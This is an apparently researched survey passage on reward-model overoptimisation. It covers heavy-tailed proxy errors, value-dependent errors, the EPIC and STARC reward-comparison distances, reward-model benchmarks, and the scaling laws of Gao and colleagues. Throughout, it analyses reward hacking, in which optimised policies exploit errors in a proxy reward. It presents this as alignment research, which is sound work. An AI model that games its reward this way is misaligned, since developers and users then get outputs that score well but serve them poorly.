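Best-of-n selection is less vulnerable to rare exploits. As Wahi notes, it can only return answers that the base policy produces, so its chance of finding an exploit depends on how common the exploit is and how many answers it samples. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the one-in-a-billion answers above would appear for about one prompt in a million.

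Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy score. The theorem covers tails that fall like an exponential of a power of the score, so it does not apply to power laws. It also does not guarantee any improvement in value.

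Developers could also cap or compress the proxy scores so that no answer can score very highly. This prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but they warn that it can create a new error where real stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one. Compression does not change the result of best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

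### Tests on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text were roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

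Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary output, and Llama would almost never write it. Producing it one percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise a policy's average score by about 0.02, whereas the exploits in the theorem require very little KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

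The tests measured the proxy score, which is the sum of value and error, rather than the error alone. A light-tailed sum suggests that both parts are light-tailed, though both could be heavy-tailed and cancel out. Sixteen thousand samples also provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find extreme scores that theirs missed.

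### Errors that depend on value

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for independent errors implies that overoptimisation should not happen. But Gao and colleagues had already observed it in experiments that used a larger reward model to represent true value. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors are not independent of value. (They also mention that the reward models in those earlier experiments, which were OpenAI's, might have heavier tails than the open ones.)

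One of their examples shows that selection can fail even when the proxy's error depends only slightly on true value. True value is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy makes no error on outputs whose value is below −1 or above 1, and on the rest it makes a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of value. But only outputs with values between −1 and 1 can have a large error, so they make up nearly all outputs that score above a very high threshold. Selection at that threshold therefore rarely finds outputs with values above 1, although they exist and the proxy scores them without error.

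Something similar happens if wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the case where both sets of scores are normally distributed and right answers have the higher mean. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, more samples help at first, but eventually the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring right one. The crossover comes at roughly n = exp(d² / 2s²) samples, where d is the difference between the means and s the difference between the standard deviations. If d is 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when s is 0.5 and about 3,000 when s is 0.25. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations would therefore make a forecast of the crossover almost useless.

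Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed errors whose size depends on the output's true value. As n grows, the selected output's value approaches the value at which errors are largest, and the result can be worse than picking an output at random. In one simulated case that failed, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

When the error depends on the true value, there may be no limit to the damage from selecting on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value goes to minus infinity. Someone who measured only the mean and variance of the error would not detect the problem.

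El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that heavy-tailed errors could arise when a system changes the people who use it. In a toy simulation, they compared 100,000 versions of a recommender using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on it gave a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. Although they do not treat this as evidence about real recommenders, it shows that a measure can correlate well with satisfaction overall and still give its highest score to a very bad option.

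### Benign, weak and strong regimes

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They distinguish three regimes. In the benign regime, optimising the proxy keeps improving the goal. In the weak regime, further optimisation has no effect on the goal, because proxy and goal are no longer correlated among top scorers. In the strong regime, the correlation is negative and further optimisation makes the goal worse.

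Papers label the same result differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" only if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law column in the earlier table falls from 89 percent to nearly 50, so Maier and colleagues would call it "strong", while Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it "weak". Kwa and colleagues would call it "catastrophic", although the selected outputs end up no worse than unselected ones.

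Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance which regime they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal and so measure the tail of the error. They think the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal, since errors in a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences can grow along many dimensions. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers should stop optimising early or restrict their models' capacity.

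The point about not knowing is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the strong regime is likely. The theorems cover a few families of distributions, and nobody has shown that errors in real proxies belong to the harmful ones. Knowing how thick the tails are may not be enough either. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where large errors coincide with low value, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A limit also has drawbacks, and if we don't know the breaking point, we don't know where to set the limit. Caution may still be right when the possible harm is irreversible, but that argument depends more on the stakes than on the thickness of the tails.

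### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable system to maximise it safely. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the best outcomes according to the proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent acting at random would meet, since random behaviour is mostly useless but harmless.

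In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, v the required probability of a safe result, and p the probability that the agent will be able to reach any particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer requires safety 90 percent of the time, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being reachable. The agent takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which is typically about a million places down the proxy's ranking. The designer does not know where the agent will stop, so about 90 percent of those million outcomes have to be safe. The expression in brackets is 8.5 bits, and the total is 8.5 million bits. A person's choice between two given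 outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million such choices.

That is a lot of human judgments but only about a megabyte of data. A reward model built on a language model also draws on a vast amount of text, which presumably contains much about what people want. The bound is prohibitive only if reachable outcomes are far rarer or safe ones much harder to specify. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are. For a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. Describing one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them.

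This assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into categories with the same reward. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a category, which they argue could be as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome. Their argument requires the outcomes in each category to be either all reachable or all unreachable. This seems too pessimistic for broad categories such as "the grid stays on", which an agent could reach in many ways. If it could reach each category 90 percent of the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 9 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how well a proxy can generalise, which is probably the most important question for real reward models.

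Their other, more encouraging main result is that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some low pressure, does better than acting with no information. This requires only that the policies an uninformed agent might choose sometimes differ in true value. At very low pressure, the change in true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true reward among those policies, so any positive covariance helps. The theorem does not give the size of the benefit or a way to find the right amount of pressure.

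Wang and colleagues propose a broader and less precise explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. They suggest that reward hacking arises because an evaluator compresses many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score. Very different answers can then receive the same score, and optimisation finds those that are easy to produce. They add that repeated training can adapt the policy and evaluator to each other and stabilise their shared blind spots, and they expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable.

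This hypothesis has no theorem or measure of compression to support it. The example of the cleaning robot with an unhackable proxy in the previous section showed that equal scores for different answers are not enough to cause harm. The worse answers must also be easier to produce or more likely to come up during training. Mutual adaptation is a useful addition because all the theorems above treat the proxy as fixed. Researchers could test the hypothesis by compressing the same evaluator to different degrees and optimising a policy equally hard against each version.

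### Which assumptions developers can check

The regression formula assumes that value and error are jointly normal, and using it requires an estimate of k, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from value rather than error. Developers can check the assumption and estimate k on ordinary outputs if they have a reference measure on the same scale as the proxy. These checks are least reliable for extreme outputs, which selection depends on most.

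Checking the tail of the error requires reference scores for high-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues used correctness on public benchmarks as the reference. They tested each of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four base policies. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. Light-tailed scores evidently don't guarantee that selection will help. Starling-7B is apparently the same model whose scores had looked roughly normal to Kwa and colleagues, yet using it to choose the best of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

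Gui and colleagues then tested which statistics could predict where a cap on the number of samples would help on separate prompts. Correctness among the top scorers had an AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), and the share of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly had an AUC of 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which needs no reference measure, had an AUC of only 0.36. This is a reason for caution about methods such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which sets how strongly to select by estimating the tail of the proxy scores for each prompt, though Gui and colleagues could not test that method directly.

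Even with perfect labels, a test shows how well a proxy works only at the amount of selection used in the test. If the proxy fails only on the top one in 10,000 outputs, the failure can change the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points under best-of-32 selection, but by up to 63 points under best-of-10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of samples can show that larger sets are safe.

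Developers can partly check independence too. Where answers are clearly right or wrong, they can compare the spread of scores among right answers with the spread among wrong ones. A wider spread among wrong answers is a warning sign. For goals like honesty or community well-being, they would first need a trustworthy reference measure. The information bound is even harder to apply, because nobody can count the outcomes open to a future system or estimate what fraction of them would be safe.

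## Comparing two reward functions without training a system

The most direct test of a proxy is to train a policy on it and score that policy on a reference measure. This is expensive, and a good proxy can fail the test if training does not optimise it well, while a bad one can pass. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome. Comparing the learned reward directly with the user's would expose the mistake earlier, but the comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour.

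### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose an agent can move from Start to End directly or through Midway, and earns nothing after reaching End. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9. The table compares the true reward with three possible proxies.

| | True reward | Shaped | Multiplied by 10 | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Midway | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Midway → End | 10 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
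| Start → End | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Return via Midway | 9 | 8 | 90 | 7.2 |
| Return going directly | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Average difference from true reward | 0 | 6.3 | 45 | 1.5 |

The altered reward is numerically the closest to the true one, but it is the only proxy that sends the agent the wrong way.

The shaped reward comes from potential shaping. A designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here Φ is 1 at Start, 10 at Midway and 0 at End. The agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on arriving at Midway and loses 10 on leaving one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. The gain and loss cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state to be subtracted, so both routes lose 1 and their order stays the same. Gleave and colleagues note that any other kind of added term changes the best policy for some reward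 in some environment.

A small numerical difference between two reward functions doesn't mean they rank policies similarly either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward scaled down almost to zero is almost equal to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and scale before comparing. The first step, canonicalisation, replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

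R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over an action A and states S and S′ drawn independently at random. In words, it adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving s and γ times the overall average. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), the subtracted average is lower by Φ(s) too, and the change cancels.

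Suppose the true reward in the example is zero for all moves not listed, and the averages weight all states equally. The three listed moves then have canonical rewards of −0.17, 5.17 and 1.83 under both the true reward and the shaped reward.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If all nine transitions between the three states are equally likely, the shaped and multiplied rewards are at distance 0 from the true reward and the altered one is at 0.22. The altered reward is fairly close, even though it gets the agent's only choice wrong, because the coverage distribution includes moves the agent can never make, such as from End back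 to Start.

EPIC comes with a bound on regret. If D is the distance, the regret from following the proxy's optimal policy is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures coverage. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. In the example, the bound is over 1,000, although the agent can lose at most 4. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guarantee that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero than as an estimate of regret.

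Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how well trained policies do. An agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal in a simulated maze. The researchers learned rewards by four methods, then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in an unseen one with the wall moved. They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it is higher near a false goal that agents rarely visit. The distances below use transitions from a policy acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two.

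| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
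| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, distance separated the two good ones from the two bad ones, even in the unseen maze. It did not predict finer differences, since the reward learned from preferences was further from the true reward than the one learned by regression but did better in the unseen maze. The two bad rewards came from adversarial methods, which train a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so checking only the policies would not have revealed that the rewards were bad.

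Mirage is more worrying. It was closer to the true reward than any learned reward when measured on random or expert behaviour, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the false goal, because it often got round the wall and then wandered off the expert's path.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC counts differences that cannot matter in the given environment. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, changing their rewards from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5 leaves the expected reward the same. Changing the reward on an impossible transition also has no effect. They call these changes S′-redistribution. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

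STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove all three. One way to canonicalise a reward function is to fix any policy, such as acting at random, and replace each action's reward with its advantage. The advantage is how much more return the agent expects from taking that action and then following the policy than from following the policy throughout. An agent that picks a route at random from Start expects a return of 7, so going to Midway has an advantage of 2 and going directly has an advantage of −2. The only move from Midway has an advantage of 0. The shaped reward gives the same advantages.

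STARC then normalises each canonical reward by dividing it by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. The altered reward gives advantages of −0.15 and 0.15, which after normalisation are the exact opposite of the true reward's. STARC therefore puts the two rewards as far apart as possible, whereas EPIC gave 0.22.

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by worst-case regret. This is the largest loss of true reward that can result from switching from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly, as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. A distance d is sound if this regret is at most U × d for some constant U, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is complete if the regret is at least L × d for some positive constant L, so a large distance means a large loss is possible. All STARC distances are sound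 and complete, and any other distance with both properties can differ from them by at most constant factors.

In the geometric picture used for hackable rewards, a STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards' arrows within the space of policies. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also requires this angle. To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues take two policies with equal proxy reward at opposite ends of a small circle inside the region of possible policies. The wider the angle, the more these policies differ in true reward.

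Their proof that EPIC is not sound starts with a reward and its negative, which have the largest possible regret. They scale both down and add the same large S′-redistribution term to each. The term doesn't affect any policy's return, so the regret stays at its maximum, but it dominates both canonical rewards and makes them almost identical. In the three-state example, adding 1,000 to both the true reward and its negative for an impossible jump from End to Midway reduces their EPIC distance to about 0.008.

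This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which is proportional to the size of the true reward and so grows with the 1,000, but it shows that the bound can be irrelevant to what the agent could gain or lose. In EPIC's defence, a jump that is impossible now might be possible in a new environment, and EPIC was designed to work without knowing which transitions can occur, whereas STARC requires at least samples of them. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can judge a reward for a different environment by using samples from that environment, but this does not help if nobody knows where the system will end up.

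Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the same norm. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, STARC ranked five rewards in the expected order, but its estimates were far off. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, whose real distance is zero, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. This is probably because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise can only increase it.

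All these comparisons need a true reward, and as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, people who use learned reward models rarely have one. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data and comparing other rewards with it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward, but that second distance remains unknown.

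### When low error guarantees low regret

Developers can usually measure a reward model's average error on a sample of labelled cases. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough error on such data guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

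For example, suppose good answers deserve a score of 0.9, and one answer in 1,000 is of a harmful type that deserves 0. A reward model that scores every good answer correctly but gives the harmful type a 1 has an average error of only 0.001. A policy that maximises this model's score always gives harmful answers and loses 0.9. An average error below 0.0009 would rule out such a policy, because the harmful type could no longer outscore the good answers. But if there were a million harmful types, at least one would make up no more than a millionth of the data, and the average error would have to be a thousand times smaller to give the same guarantee. How low the error must be therefore depends on how rare the worst cases are in the data.

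Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The protection this gives depends on how far the policy moves. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a KL divergence of more than 25 nats during training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At 25 nats, a policy could always give answers that the starting policy gives once in 70 billion attempts.

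Some guarantees hold even when the data cover only part of what a policy could do. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that RLHF can still guarantee performance if the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalising them. For instance, with scores between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy makes no answer more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites a related theorem showing that a fixed dataset is enough to find a policy that performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Neither result guarantees a policy close to the best one available if the data rarely include what the best policy would do.

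### Benchmarks for reward models

For language models, researchers mostly measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy avoids the problems of scale and shaping because it depends only on the order of scores for the same prompt. It also ignores how far apart the scores are.

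*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original benchmark. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 percent. The six equally weighted domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Items in the ties domain have several correct answers, as when a question asks for a colour of the rainbow. On these items, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers' scores should be larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

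How well a reward model's accuracy predicts results depends on how developers use it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, because they had been built from a different model than the policy.

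Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. They measured what share of the gain from optimising the true reward remained when they optimised a proxy instead. This share correlated with the proxy's accuracy at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

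The link is weaker among publicly available reward models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on 13 of them, with another reward model as the reference. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, the original RewardBench score correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Accuracy probably predicts less about public reward models because they differ in training data, base model and much else, whereas Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in the amount of label noise.

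Newer benchmarks try to predict policy quality better by changing what counts as correct. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates reward models that write out a rationale before choosing an answer. The accuracy of their choices predicted policy quality poorly, but a score that also considered the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests agreement with individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-n selection and PPO.

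### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these differences determine how fast a policy can learn.

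Suppose a policy gives a good, a mediocre and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts one of the three pairs, the mediocre and bad answers, in the wrong order. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. The good answer exceeds the average by 0.01 under the accurate model and 0.63 under the inaccurate one, so its probability initially rises about 63 times faster with the less accurate model.

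Razin and colleagues use the term reward variance for the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Putting reward models on a common scale does not prevent this slowdown, because a model's scores can vary widely over answers the policy never gives and hardly at all over those it does. Since reward variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

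They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate proxy by squeezing the true scores closer together while keeping their order. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy did better than the true reward itself. This advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

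After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. The experiment does show that a policy can have high regret because it has barely learned anything, even when the proxy and true reward agree, so a poor policy doesn't prove that the proxy is misleading.

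Shang and colleagues add that some errors in a proxy reward can help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the policy initially gave the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first made it give the mediocre answer almost every time, and this lasted a long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 avoided this delay, and the policy learned to give the best answer. They also trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the outset, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

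A measure of accuracy based on this theory does not count a wrong ordering as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since training would not make those answers more likely. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

### Which cases to average over

Every measure here averages agreement over some set of cases, and changing the set can change which reward function scores better. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. The model trained only on the dataset ranked 76 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly but only 59 percent of the policy's. The model trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66 percent of the policy's. A developer who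 chose by accuracy on the dataset would have picked the model that was least accurate on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that such models tend to train policies poorly and to cause reward hacking.

Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve predictions. The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-n selection when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and the results of PPO when it compared excellent answers with middling ones. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model must still be able to distinguish among the best answers.

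The ideal test would therefore use the answers the policy gives after training, which do not exist until someone has trained it. In a maze, a broad mixture of behaviour is a reasonable substitute because a wandering agent will eventually come across the false goal, but a language model has too many possible answers for this to work. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proves that developers do not need good initial coverage if they keep collecting comparisons during training and deliberately explore answers about which the reward model is uncertain. However, there is no exact formula for that uncertainty in a neural network, so developers have to approximate it.

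## Experiments in which a large reward model stands in for people

A proxy's accuracy before optimisation only weakly predicts the effects of optimising against it, so researchers also optimise policies against proxies and observe the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this affordable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a gold reward model in place of human raters, and many later experiments copy their design.

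### The design

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. The researchers held back 10 percent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero.

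One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one ranked highest by a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the regular patterns appear only in averages over many prompts.

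### The two curves

On average, the gold score rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold score is approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means that those gains erode sooner. The second formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

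The square root has a theoretical basis. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the largest gain in a reward that any method can achieve for a given KL divergence. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this gain is σ√(2KL), which is proportional to d. Proxy scores in the experiments did eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They interpret β mostly as extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold score fall.

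The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (illustrative values), the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
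| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at 100 samples loses 6 percent of the best possible gain, and going on to 60,000 loses 7 percent. The gold score would not return to zero until about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, a developer would stop sampling because of the cost long before overoptimisation did much harm.

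Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, the peak comes at about 106 nats when β is 0.3 and about 403 when β is 0.25. A developer who estimated β slightly wrong could stop far too early or far too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. The formula then predicted the gold scores well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so their formulas predict how the gold score changes but not the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

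### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, increasing the size of the proxy raised the peak gold score and made the later decline less severe. The coefficients changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and almost all the improvement came from a smaller β.

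More data helped too, once there was enough of it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. The public reward models in the previous section suggest that this doesn't hold across models built in different ways, which would limit developers' ability to predict robustness from held-out error.

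Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same proxy gap for both. The gold score also peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The larger policy started with better answers, so it gained less from optimisation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two policies, both probably too weak to show adversarial Goodhart.

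### What KL divergence measures

The same experiments suggest that KL divergence is an unreliable measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimisation. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports a similar difference on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the largest gain possible for its KL divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short.

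A policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, which increases KL divergence without optimising the proxy. The same KL divergence, such as 20 nats, can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation depending on the method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

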